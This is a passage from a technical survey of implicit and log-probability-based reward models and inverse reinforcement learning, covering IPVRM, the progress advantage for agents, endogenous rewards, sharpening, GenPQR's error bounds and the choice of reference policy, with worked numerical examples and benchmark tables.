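Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that training an implicit process reward model constrains only the sum of the log-ratios over a finished solution, but people use the model to score unfinished ones. Training doesn't determine how that sum is divided among the tokens, so the network may learn a division that rewards formatting.

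The objection is more about the data than the formula. If training determined the total for every possible answer, Yuan and colleagues' identity would determine every partial sum too. But training uses only a few solutions per problem, so most of those totals depend on how the network generalizes.

Gao and colleagues' remedy, IPVRM, directly trains the score of every partial solution to predict whether the finished solution was correct. The score after t tokens is the sum of the log-ratios divided by t. Over many solutions, the labels reflect how often the model that wrote the solutions succeeds from that point, although a partial solution containing a mistake can still be labeled "correct". The loss also pushes the scores of successful and unsuccessful solutions apart by a margin, so the scores aren't calibrated probabilities.

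A pair of language models can't represent such probabilities exactly. Suppose a solution can start with either of two tokens, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. The first leads to success 90% of the time and the second 10%. For σ of the log-ratio to equal 0.9 at β = 1, the trained model would have to give the first token a probability of 4.5. IPVRM therefore keeps the form of the log-ratio but trains it to match a value that the soft Bellman equation doesn't define.

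ProcessBench tests whether a judge can find mistakes in mathematical solutions. The table gives average F1 scores, which account for both missed errors and false alarms, for reward models built on four base models.

| Base model | DPO log-ratio | Yuan and colleagues' cross-entropy | Q-RM | IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 38.2 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
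| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.5 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.9 | 30.0 | 37.7 | 38.3 |

The methods scored much closer together when choosing among whole solutions written by the model that had supplied the training data. With Qwen3-8B, IPVRM and both older log-ratio methods were within 0.1 points of each other. This fits the objection, since the older methods do train on the sum. But the ProcessBench solutions also have a different format from the training data, so the test can't separate the effect of poorly determined step scores from that of poor generalisation to a new format.

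IPVRM's training doesn't fully match its use either. Gao and colleagues compute F1 from the log-ratios of the current step alone, because this score worked better than the cumulative one for every implicit model they tried. *FreePRM* (2025) also labels steps by the final result but doesn't use the inversion, and it reports an F1 of 53.0 on the same benchmark. So labelling every step may account for much of IPVRM's gain.

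In reinforcement learning with Qwen3-8B, adding IPVRM's scores to the checker's marks raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.5% to 36.3%, compared with 34.3% for DPO log-ratios. A version that also adjusted likely tokens the model hadn't chosen reached 37.7%.

### Progress advantage for agents

Agents that use tools or talk to people are harder to judge, partly because their environments are unpredictable. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) trains a log-ratio on pairs of whole attempts and sums it over the agent's actions. As in the earlier search example, this sum leaves out the randomness in the environment's replies.

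Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, treat the reward as unrecoverable and use the log-ratio as an advantage instead. Their method needs no new training. It compares the token probabilities of a released model that has been through reinforcement learning, such as Qwen3.5-9B, with those of an earlier version, such as Qwen3.5-9B-Base. The log-ratio identity also holds in random environments, so for an optimal policy this comparison gives the soft advantage, which they call the progress advantage.

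The progress advantage scores a decision by its prospects, regardless of the result. This helps find an agent's mistakes but makes it harder to choose the attempt that worked.

An experiment with two puzzle games illustrates the difference. Oh and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on each game themselves, so they knew the true reference. In Sokoban, where the result of each move is certain, the progress advantage picked a successful attempt out of 128 for each of 64 starting positions. In FrozenLake, where a move goes as intended only 80% of the time, it beat random choice but fell far short of picking a successful attempt whenever there was one. Of their tests, this one comes closest to checking the formula, and the results fit it.

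On four benchmarks for tool-using agents, each model made eight attempts at every task, and the attempt with the best score was kept. The average success rate was 38.8% for Gemma4-4B and 62.1% for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 33.1% and 54.7% for a random attempt. Choosing with any of three trained reward models gave at most 33.6% and 54.9%. Most of the gain came from online shopping and airline customer service. On AgentDojo, a set of general tool-use tasks, a single attempt that always took the most likely token did better than the chosen attempt.

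The progress advantage also predicted whether an attempt at an airline task would succeed. A successful attempt had a 72% to 87% chance of scoring above a failed one across four models, though there were only 50 tasks. On retail tasks this chance was 66% to 72%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better as a judge for three of the four models.

Part of the success may come from choosing how to combine token scores. Oh and colleagues picked the best rule for each use, such as averaging over tokens and then taking the minimum over steps, although they report that one fixed rule still beat the other methods. A plain sum would tend to favour long attempts, because the average log-ratio of a model's own tokens is positive.

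These benchmark results test generalisation more than the formula, since the released models learned from many tasks and rewards that their makers haven't described. Oh and colleagues say their assumption of near-optimality is "barely falsifiable" for such models. They argue that the assumption also covers training without a KL penalty, because PPO's clipping keeps the policy close to the reference. But clipping limits each update relative to a recent policy, and a policy can stay close to its reference without being the best one at that distance. The log-ratio is still the exact advantage for some reward, as it is for any policy, and the benchmarks suggest this reward is related to task success.

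## Rewards from one model's log-probabilities (2024–2025)

A log-ratio compares a trained model with a reference. Several papers claim that one model is enough to recover a reward, because a network trained only to predict text already contains one. They treat the people who wrote the text as the expert and the model as a clone of them.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, came to the idea by fine-tuning language models with IQ-Learn. They rewrote its objective as ordinary next-token training plus a penalty. Averaged over the demonstrations, training minimises

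−log π(a|s) + λ( log π(a|s) + v(s) − γv(s') )²,

where v is the soft value in units of β and the bracket is the reward given by the inverse soft Bellman operator, in the same units. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training. With the penalty, T5 and PaLM 2 models did slightly better at mathematics, summarising and translation, and their answers were more varied.

The researchers also checked the rewards by adding them up over each sampled answer and comparing the totals with standard quality measures. When the model had also trained on some of its own samples, the rank correlation was 0.17 for mathematics, 0.43 for translation and between 0.41 and 0.65 for summaries. With ordinary training (λ = 0), it was close to zero, between −0.05 and 0.04. But this test pooled answers to different prompts, and ordinary training doesn't determine the reward's level for each prompt, so the test may understate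 how well a model's probabilities rank answers to the same prompt.

### Logits read as soft action-values

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that ordinary training is enough. They start from IQ-Learn's objective without its penalty on the reward. What remains is proportional to the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, and next-token training maximises exactly that. A model's logits are therefore one solution, and at β = 1 they can serve directly as the soft action-values Q. With γ = 1, the inverse soft Bellman operator turns them into what the paper calls the endogenous reward:

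**r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s') = β log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s').**

Anyone with access to the model's logits can compute this reward without further training. Summing the token rewards over a whole answer cancels the intermediate values and leaves β log π(y|x) + V(x). V(x) is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so the reward ranks those answers by log-probability.

The missing penalty was the only part of IQ-Learn that fixed the level of Q in each state. Suppose a text can continue with either of two tokens, with logits 2 and 1. Their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and V is 2.31. Logits of 7 and 6 give the same probabilities but raise V to 7.31. The reward for the text's last token then falls by 5, and the rewards for both next tokens rise by 5. The training loss depends only on probabilities, so it is the same for both versions. Li, Xu and colleagues accept that even perfect knowledge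 of the writers' policy wouldn't reveal the true reward, and they describe their own reward as a shaped version of log π.

*LC-ERD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) claims that the recovered reward is unique because normalising the softmax over the vocabulary anchors the potential. This is wrong, since both pairs of logits above pass through the same softmax and give different rewards. The paper's formula for the gradient of the loss also contradicts the claim. For each logit, the gradient is proportional to the model's probability minus the frequency in the data. These differences sum to zero over the vocabulary, so the loss never pushes all the logits in a state up or down together. Their common level depends on the initial weights and on how changes elsewhere in the network affect it.

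Chen, Jiang and colleagues add that the unique reward is the one with the smallest norm, but nothing in next-token training favours small rewards. Normalisation would fix the potential if one also adopted the convention that every state has a soft value of zero, and the reward would then be β log π.

### From quadratic to linear error

Since the token rewards are undetermined, Li, Xu and colleagues analyse comparisons between whole answers to the same prompt. They assume that the writers' policy π_E is optimal for some true reward plus an entropy bonus. If log π_E and log π differ by at most ε for any token after any text, the log-probability of an answer with H tokens is wrong by at most Hε. The difference between two such answers' rewards is then wrong by at most 2βHε. The Bradley–Terry curve has a slope of at most 1/4, so the predicted preference probability is within βHε/2 of the true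 one.

Cao and colleagues' theorem implies that the assumption of optimality excludes almost no policy, but the assumption does define the "true reward" as β log π_E(y|x), up to a function of the prompt. An answer that writers give twice as often as another to the same prompt therefore has a reward higher by β log 2, whether or not it is correct. The condition on ε is much more restrictive. For 500-token answers and β = 1, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.004, and this has to hold even for rare tokens and for texts unlike anything in the training data.

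A second theorem concerns π_RL, the policy that maximises the endogenous reward with no entropy bonus. If the true reward for each token lies between 0 and 1, the original model's total true reward falls short of the writers' by at most O(H²ε), and π_RL's by at most O(Hε).

The quadratic bound reflects compounding errors. An early mistake leads the model to texts that the writers wouldn't have produced, so the possible loss at each token grows with the number of tokens before it, and 1 + 2 + … + H is about H²/2. The linear bound takes three steps:

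1. Replace V in the endogenous reward with the true soft value function. This is potential shaping, so π_RL is still optimal, and under the new reward it does at least as well as the writers.
2. The new reward differs from the true one only by β(log π − log π_E) at each token, which adds up to at most βHε over an answer.
3. Count this error once for the writers' answers and once for π_RL's. The total is 2βHε.

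The linear bound is correct, but the advantage over the original model depends on whether entropy is counted. The writers supposedly maximise reward plus entropy, while the theorem counts only reward. Suppose a model has learned the writers' probabilities for three answers exactly, and they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 1 and V(x) = 0, the writers and the model both have an expected reward of −1.03. The policy π_RL always gives the first answer and gets −0.69, which is higher only because π_RL is less random. With the entropy bonus included, the writers and the model score 0 and π_RL still scores −0.69.

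Any policy p scores V(x) − β KL(p‖π_E) on the objective with the bonus, by the one-state calculation of Schulman and colleagues. The original model therefore falls short of V(x) by β KL(π‖π_E), which is at most βHε. So the bound for ordinary next-token training is already linear in H when the model is scored on the objective that the theorem assumes the writers have.

### The endogenous reward as a judge

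Li, Xu and colleagues tested the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RM-Bench, where a judge must pick the better of two answers. The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with that of two trained reward models and a method that asks the same Qwen model whether an answer is good.

| Judge | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
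| Skywork reward model (8B) | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron reward model (340B) | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 69.5 |
| Yes-or-no question | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 64.6 |

The endogenous reward matched trained reward models without any reward training, but this result depends on its chat scores. It scored below both trained models in mathematics and code, and it scored 49.4% on the comparisons that the benchmark classes as hard, no better than guessing.

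The reward also changes with the instruction, because the probability of an answer depends on the text before it. The reward matched 77% of preferences from academic settings when the instruction was written for that domain, and 30% when it was written for entertainment.

These tests are weak evidence that text prediction alone produces a good judge. Qwen's developers had trained this model on preferences as well as demonstrations, so its log-probabilities could reflect what annotators liked.

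The score in the experiments also differs from the one in the theory because it gives later tokens less weight, as an appendix explains. In most of the tests the weight falls by 5% with each token, so the first 20 tokens get 64% of the total weight in a long answer. With unequal weights, the values no longer cancel. Adding 5 to every logit for the second token, after a particular first token, changes no probability but lowers the score of an answer that starts with that first token by 0.25. Two models with identical probabilities could therefore rank answers differently. Using the same discount in the extraction formula, with γV(s') in place of V(s'), would have made the values cancel.

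### Training a model on its own log-probabilities

Li, Xu and colleagues then used a frozen copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to compute the endogenous reward and trained another copy to maximize it. The training used no information about which answers were correct. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%, with the largest gain on Minerva, from 12.1% to 22.8%.

If the reward for an answer y to a prompt x is α log π(y|x), where π is the frozen model and α sets the scale, then the term V(x) does not affect the optimal policy, because it is the same for every answer to x. With an entropy bonus of weight β, the optimal policy is the softmax of the reward divided by β, which is proportional to π^(α/β). When β = α, the optimal policy is π itself, as the inversion guarantees, so training the model on its own reward does not change it.

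With a KL penalty of weight β that keeps the new policy close to π, the optimum is

**π(y|x) exp( α log π(y|x)/β ) / Z(x) = π(y|x)^(1+α/β) / Z(x).**

Raising probabilities to a power above 1 makes likely answers likelier and leaves their order unchanged. The table shows this for the three answers.

| Training objective | Exponent | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus, β = α | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
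| KL penalty, β = α | 2 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| KL penalty, β = α/4 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Accuracy rises from 50% to 92% if the first answer is correct, but falls from 30% to 7% if the second is. The Qwen run used a KL weight of 0.01. For an undiscounted reward with α = 1, that weight would give an exponent of 101 at the optimum, though training may well stop far short of it.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, derive the same formula for α = 1 and call the effect sharpening. They accept that a model can't gain information by training on its own output, and explain the gains in terms of computation. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable one is NP-hard in the worst case. A model can therefore assign good answers a high probability without producing them, and training makes them easier to produce.

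For example, suppose one opening has probability 0.6 and ten equally likely continuations, while another has probability 0.4 and only one continuation. Choosing the likeliest token at each step leads to the first opening, where each complete answer has probability 0.06. The likeliest complete answer starts with the second opening and has probability 0.4. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers raises its share to 0.82, whereas squaring the probabilities token by token lowers it to 0.31. So sharpening the distribution over whole answers can favor an answer that lowering the sampling temperature makes less likely.

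Sharpening can also reduce accuracy. If the ten continuations are all wordings of the correct answer, it cuts the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 18%.

Huang and colleagues tested whether sharpening helps by sampling 50 answers to each problem and keeping the one with the highest probability under the model. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat choosing the most likely token at each step. For Phi-3.5-Mini on the MATH benchmark, correct answers had noticeably higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones. Fine-tuning on the selected answers also improved performance.

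Li, Xu and colleagues attribute their gains to correcting compounding errors. In their example, the original model drifts from a solution into writing Python code and imagining its output, while the trained model solves the problem concisely. This explanation is compatible with sharpening, since a model that sticks to its most probable answers will drift less. But the experiment compares the trained model only with the original, not with the most probable of several samples from the original, so it provides no evidence that the training did more than sharpen.

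The researchers also argue that a second round would achieve nothing, because π_RL is already optimal for the reward extracted from it. By the same argument, the first round would achieve nothing either if it used an entropy bonus of the matching weight. With a KL penalty, a second round would change the policy. If each round squares the probabilities, two rounds raise them to the fourth power. The researchers warn that a model rewarded in this way could amplify its own biases and factual errors, and the formula implies this for any error that is also the model's most likely answer.

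Chen, Jiang and colleagues report that LC-ERD raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on MATH from 46.2% to 65.2%, compared with 53.9% for the endogenous reward. LC-ERD samples 64 answers to each problem, keeps only those that pass a check of the final result, and pulls the model's logits towards a weighted average over them. The check is another source of the gains, because it can use the known correct answer, which the model's probabilities don't contain.

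### Subtracting a half-trained checkpoint

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, look for the reward in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where a pretrained model learns to imitate good answers. They prove the same equivalence with IQ-Learn for γ = 1 and no penalty on the reward. They then drop the values, which only shape the reward, leaving log π_SFT.

This reward has an obvious flaw. Log-probabilities are never positive, so each extra token tends to lower the total, and a model can earn more by stopping early. The remedy is to subtract the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning:

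r(s,a) = log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_half(a|s).

The researchers fine-tuned four pretrained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained them further with this reward on the same prompts. GPT-4o rated the final models' answers above the SFT models' answers 55% to 67% of the time on three sets of instructions. The method also beat two other ways of reusing demonstrations in 15 of 16 comparisons. The table shows win rates against the SFT model on Arena-Hard for three choices of reward.

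| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log π_SFT − log π_half | 62.5% | 55.2% | 60.7% | 58.9% |
| log π_SFT + V(s) − V(s') | 59.3% | 52.9% | 51.8% | 56.0% |
| log π_SFT | 46.4% | 44.9% | 40.3% | 48.1% |

The last row is the most direct test of the log-probability as a reward, and training on it made all four models worse. Training on the endogenous reward, shown in the middle row, helped. Yet Li, Vu and colleagues prove that the two rewards have the same expected policy gradient, because they differ only by shaping, so the endogenous reward must favour short answers just as much. If the runs used the rewards as the paper defines them, the gap of 8 to 13 points must come from the mechanics of training, such as noise or clipping.

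The same caution applies to the value of scoring each token. On AlpacaEval, Mistral won 61.0% of comparisons when trained with token-level rewards and 46.6% when trained with the same total given at the end of the answer. Moving the reward to the end is also shaping, so a difference this large is better evidence of noisy updates than of which tokens deserved credit. The researchers do give an example of credit assignment, in which they changed an overtime multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2 in the solution to a wage problem. The wrong digit received a low reward, while most other tokens' rewards barely changed.

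The paper's theoretical guarantees don't explain the gains. One theorem bounds the error in the reward by the error in the policy, but it assumes a strongly convex penalty on the reward, and the equivalence with fine-tuning assumes no penalty. The theorem's proof takes the correct reward to be the one that minimises the penalty, which for a squared penalty is a reward of zero everywhere. An appendix treats the log-probabilities of both checkpoints as shaped versions of one reward. If they were, the two checkpoints would be the same policy and the difference between their log-probabilities would be zero.

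The difference is useful because the checkpoints assign different probabilities to the same answers. Li, Vu and colleagues describe it as measuring the competence gained in the second half of fine-tuning, which fits the formula. With a KL penalty of weight β that keeps the policy close to π_SFT, the optimal policy is proportional to π_SFT × (π_SFT/π_half)^(1/β), so it continues the change that fine-tuning began. Suppose the halfway checkpoint gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the finished model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives them 0.24, 0.21 and 0.55. The third answer becomes the most likely even though both models ranked it last, which could not happen by sharpening either model alone.

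## Estimating the reward with known error (2025–2026)

Anyone with a language model's weights can compute the exact probability of each token it wrote, but a researcher studying patients or drivers has only a record of what they did and must estimate the probability of each action. The reward recovered by inverting those probabilities is therefore also an estimate. Since 2025, several papers have worked out how large its error can be.

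*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) splits the problem into two standard statistical tasks. Its method, GenPQR (generalized policy-to-Q-to-reward), needs only recorded states, actions and next states, plus a normalisation that the analyst chooses.

### From a classifier to a reward

The normalisation fixes a weighted average of the rewards in each state:

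Σ ν(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s).

The analyst chooses both the weights ν, which add up to 1 in each state, and the average g. Putting all the weight on one action gives the anchor action. Equal weights with g = 0 make the rewards in each state add up to zero. The method then has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the action from the state. Its log-probabilities estimate log π(a|s).
2. Find the function F that satisfies F(s,a) = β log π(a|s) − g(s) + γE[ Σ ν(a'|s') F(s',a') ].
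3. Compute the reward r(s,a) = F(s,a) − Σ ν(b|s) F(s,b) + g(s).

F is the ordinary action-value, without the soft action-value's entropy bonus, for an agent that picks actions according to ν and earns β log π(a|s) − g(s) at each step. The equation for F is linear, and for γ below 1 it has exactly one solution, which can be found by iteration starting from F = 0. Each iteration computes the right side of the equation for every recorded transition, using the recorded next state, and then fits a new F to these values by regression on s and a.

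To see why the result fits the policy, let v(s) = −Σ ν(a|s) F(s,a). Substituting step 2 into step 3 gives r(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')], which is Cao and colleagues' formula for the rewards that fit the policy. Averaging step 3 with the weights ν gives g(s), as required.

The table shows the method applied to the two-state agent with two normalisations. The first uses equal weights and g = 0. For the second, suppose another dataset records the rewards the agent received in each state, but not which action earned them. The rewards average −0.70 in A and 0.73 in B. We use these averages as g and the agent's own policy as ν.

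| | True reward | Equal weights, g = 0 | Weights π, g from outcome data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | −0.22 | 0.64 | −0.22 |
| A, go | −2.61 | −0.64 | −2.61 |
| B, stay | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| B, go | 1.08 | −0.25 | 1.08 |
| Probability of "go" with B locked | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

Each normalisation selects exactly one reward, but only the second selects the true one, because the agent's real rewards satisfy it. The evidence that they satisfy it comes from the outcome data, not from the record of actions.

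### The bias from seeing one next state

Repeated regression may look roundabout. An obvious alternative is to choose Q by minimising the squared difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation. But the equation contains the average value of the next state, and a record with continuous states almost never shows two next states for the same state and action. With only one next state, Kang shows that the squared difference is too large on average by

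γ² × the variance of V(s').

Suppose an action has zero reward and leads to A or B with equal probability, where V(A) = 0, V(B) = 2 and γ = 0.5. Its correct Q-value is 0.5. An estimate from a single observed next state is either 0 or 1, so the squared error is always 0.25, even though the Bellman equation holds exactly. More data doesn't reduce this sampling error, but moving V(A) and V(B) closer together does. A small move reduces it in proportion to the size of the move, while the error from violating the Bellman equation grows only with the square of that size. Minimizing the total squared error therefore underestimates how much the next states differ in value.

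The regressions in GenPQR avoid this bias because each round takes the next state's value from the previous round's F. The new fit can't change the variance of those values, so least squares finds their average.

GLADIUS, a 2025 method by Kang, Yoganarasimhan and colleagues, corrects the squared error by subtracting γ²(V(s') − ζ(s,a))², where ζ is a second learned function that predicts the value of the next state. When ζ(s,a) is the true average of V(s'), this removes exactly the extra term. In the example, ζ is 1, the subtracted amount is 0.25, and the corrected error is zero. Any other ζ would subtract more on average, so the right ζ makes the corrected error largest. Training therefore alternates between changing Q to reduce the corrected error and changing ζ to increase it.

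### Why rare actions are poorly priced

The reward contains β log π(a|s), so a relative error in the estimated probability becomes an absolute error in the reward. Estimating a probability of 0.50 as 0.51 changes the reward by 0.02β. Estimating 0.01 as 0.02, the same absolute error in probability, changes it by 0.69β.

If an observer sees n visits to a state and counts the actions, the typical error in log π is about √((1 − π)/(nπ)). For 1,000 visits this gives:

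| True probability | Expected count | Typical error in log π |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.31 |
| 0.001 | 1 | About 1 |

In the last row, the action has a 37% chance of never appearing. If it never appears, its estimated log-probability and reward are both minus infinity. A classifier would give a finite number, but that number would depend on how the classifier extrapolates from other states.

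A common remedy is to clip the probabilities. The GenPQR experiments raised any estimate below 0.01 to 0.01. This keeps the rewards finite but biases them, because an action the agent takes once in 10,000 times now looks no worse than one it takes once in 100. Clipping understates the gap between these two actions by 4.6β, and the problem is worst for the most consistent experts.

How far an error spreads depends on the normalisation. With an anchor, an error in another action's probability affects only that action's reward. But if the estimate of the anchor's log-probability is too low by e in every state, every other action's reward is too high by βe. With equal weights, every action's log-probability affects the value of the state, so one very rare action can distort all the rewards. Weighting actions by the agent's own policy gives rare actions little influence.

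The theorem for GenPQR expresses this through C, the largest ratio ν(a|s)/π(a|s) in any state:

error in r ≤ √C × [ error in F + (1 + γ√D/(1 − γ)) × error in β log π ].

The errors are root-mean-square averages over the recorded states and actions, and the error in F is the error the regressions add once the policy estimate is fixed. D multiplies C by two further ratios, which measure how well the record covers the states that an agent following ν would visit. In the best case, C and D are both 1 and the factor on the policy error is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. If the agent takes the anchor only 1% of the time, C is 100 and D is at least 100. Under the bound, the reward's error can then be 910 times the error in the log-probabilities at γ = 0.9. This worst case seems very pessimistic for most data, but it shows why a rare anchor is a bad choice.

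Classifiers are usually trained to minimize the KL divergence from the true policy, but this formula uses a slightly different error. Converting one into the other introduces a further factor of √(2/p), where p is the smallest probability of any action in any state. This factor is about 14 for p = 0.01 and 45 for p = 0.001.

Even a small bound allows large errors in the rewards of rare actions, because the average weights each action by its probability. An error of 5 in the reward of an action with probability 0.001 adds only 0.025 to the mean squared error.

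### Tests against Deep PQR

GenPQR extends Deep PQR, which Sinong Geng and colleagues introduced in 2020. Deep PQR also estimates the policy first and then a value function, but it requires an anchor action. It learns the anchor action's value only from transitions where the agent took that action, then fits the reward with a further regression. GenPQR learns F from all transitions and needs no final regression.

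*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* compares the two in a simulated environment with five actions and γ = 0.9, giving both the same policy estimate. The table shows the mean squared error of the recovered rewards over 100 repetitions.

| Demonstrations | Share of actions that are the anchor | Deep PQR | GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
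| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR's advantage over Deep PQR is largest when there are few anchor transitions to learn from. In a test that increased the number of actions to 40 but kept 2,500 demonstrations, the anchor appeared only about 800 times. Deep PQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

The tools used for each step also mattered. With 1,000 demonstrations, a plain classifier gave an error of 0.37, compared with 0.63 for a policy learned by AIRL, and the whole procedure took less than a fifth of the time. But replacing the neural network in the regressions with boosted decision trees, another off-the-shelf method, raised the error to 1.07, worse than Deep PQR's 0.79.

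A further experiment, with 20 actions, added outcome data as in the two-state example. This second dataset recorded states and noisy rewards but no actions. With 100 trajectories of outcomes, this normalisation did about as well as the anchor. With 5,000, its error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with the anchor and 2.25 for Deep PQR. Giving the method the exact policy and exact average rewards reduced the error to 0.10, so about half of the error came from estimating those two inputs.

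In all these tests, the anchor's true reward was zero and the agent was soft-optimal with a known temperature. The tests therefore measure how well the methods estimate a correctly normalised reward, but not what happens when the normalisation is wrong. Transitions were almost entirely deterministic, so the tests provide little evidence about how the methods handle random next states.

### Other targets and other guarantees

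Three other analyses estimate different quantities. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use least squares to choose among the rewards that fit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Van der Laan and colleagues construct confidence intervals, mainly for how much reward a policy would collect.

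| Analysis | What it estimates | What selects one reward | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenPQR | Reward of each action | A known weighted average in each state | Bound combining policy and regression errors |
| Belomestny and colleagues | "Canonical" least-squares reward | Least squares over the expert's long-run visits | Error bound that holds with high probability |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | Weights on the features | The choice of features | Squared error falling as 1/n for n demonstrations |
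| Van der Laan and colleagues | Policy values and features of the reward | Nothing for value differences, otherwise a known weighted average | Confidence intervals valid in large samples |

Belomestny and colleagues account for the dependence between successive observations of one expert. They estimate the policy by maximum likelihood with a penalty on complexity, then bound the reward's error in terms of the policy's KL error. When the transition probabilities are also unknown, they approximate them with a limited set of basis functions, which adds an approximation term to the bound. They say that entropy regularisation and least squares together resolve the ambiguity of the reward, by which they mean that the method selects one of the rewards that fit. As with IQ-Learn's penalty, there is no particular reason to expect the selected reward to be the expert's true one.

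Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study tasks with a fixed number of steps. Their method looks for the feature weights under which the soft-optimal policy collects the same average features as the expert. According to them, earlier error bounds for this kind of method shrank only as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Their bound shrinks as 1/n, so 100 times as many demonstrations improve it a hundredfold rather than tenfold. They also prove that if transitions are deterministic and the true reward is in the class, no method can achieve an error below order βd/n, where d is the number of features.

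This analysis has no anchor, and the analyst normalises the reward by choosing features that can't reproduce potential shaping. The theorem requires every change in the feature weights to change the agent's behaviour. If each state and action had its own feature, some changes would amount to shaping, which leaves behaviour the same, and the condition would fail. If the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the chosen features, the guarantee applies to the best-fitting reward that is. The error is measured by its effect on behaviour, so the bound is weakest for the feature weights that influence the expert's choices least.

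A guarantee about behaviour alone is much easier to satisfy than one about the reward itself. *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, 2024) proves that, with on the order of 1/ε² samples from the environment, its algorithm finds a reward for which the expert is within ε of optimal, provided the reward class contains one. The expert is exactly optimal for every reward that fits its policy, including the log-probability reward.

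### Confidence intervals without a normalisation

Van der Laan and colleagues show that the difference between two policies' expected total rewards is the same for every reward that fits the learned policy, because shaping adds the same amount to both totals. Starting from B, the two-state agent collects 0.74 on average, and a policy of always staying collects 0.98. Under the log-probability reward, the totals are −1.26 and −1.02, so the difference is 0.24 in both cases. This holds only if the discount factor and transition probabilities stay the same, so it covers removing an action but not changing where an action leads.

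Inserting an estimated policy directly into the formula for this difference gives a biased answer, since flexible learning methods smooth their estimates. Van der Laan and colleagues add a correction computed from the prediction errors in the data. In simulations with 10,000 trajectories, the correction cut the bias from 0.082 to 0.014 for the value of a fixed policy and from 0.064 to 0.009 for an agent that re-optimises after losing some options. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 97% and 94% of runs, respectively, and in 94% and 90% with 2,500 trajectories.

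They then returned to the contraceptive choices that Hotz and Miller had studied, reconstructing the histories of 2,104 couples. With γ = 0.95, making sterilisation unavailable would change the expected discounted number of births by −0.004 (95% interval −0.019 to 0.011). In the model, most couples who would have chosen sterilisation use temporary contraception instead. In a second dataset, of 731 illnesses among employed people, ruling out doctor visits in the first three days reduced the expected discounted number of visits by 0.225 (0.197 to 0.253).

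In both cases, removing the option raised the expected discounted reward, by 0.39 for the couples and 0.38 for the patients. These totals leave out the private shocks, or equivalently the entropy bonus, so they don't show that people are better off without the option. Removing "go" in B likewise raises the two-state agent's expected reward from 0.74 to 0.98 but lowers its soft value from 2 to 0.98. When the shocks are counted, an agent of this kind never gains from losing an option.

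For the illness data, van der Laan and colleagues also estimated the rewards themselves, with working without seeing a doctor as the anchor. The reward for staying home without seeing a doctor at the start of an illness was 0.18 at γ = 0.90, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.43. At γ = 0.99 it was 0.86, far outside that interval. The intervals account only for sampling error and take the discount factor and the anchor as given, but the choices alone can't show which discount factor is right.

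## Two checkpoints and the choice of reference policy (2026)

A reward computed from two checkpoints of a language model has no sampling error, but it depends on the choice of reference policy. This choice became a practical question in 2026, because several groups began training models on the log-ratio between two other models.

### What depends on the reference

Take an agent with reward r and a KL penalty of weight β for leaving π_ref. For any other policy ρ that gives every action a positive probability,

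r(s,a) − β log( π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) = [ r(s,a) + β log( π_ref(a|s)/ρ(a|s) ) ] − β log( π(a|s)/ρ(a|s) ).

Replacing π_ref by ρ therefore only adds β log(π_ref/ρ) to the reward. The equation holds for every policy π, so even a half-trained agent gets the same score under both descriptions. Watching the agent learn wouldn't help an observer choose between them.

The reference policy in effect determines which behaviour counts as habit and which as preference. With a uniform reference, anything the agent does more often than chance counts as preference. The recovered reward is zero when the reference is the agent's own policy, because all of its behaviour then counts as habit.

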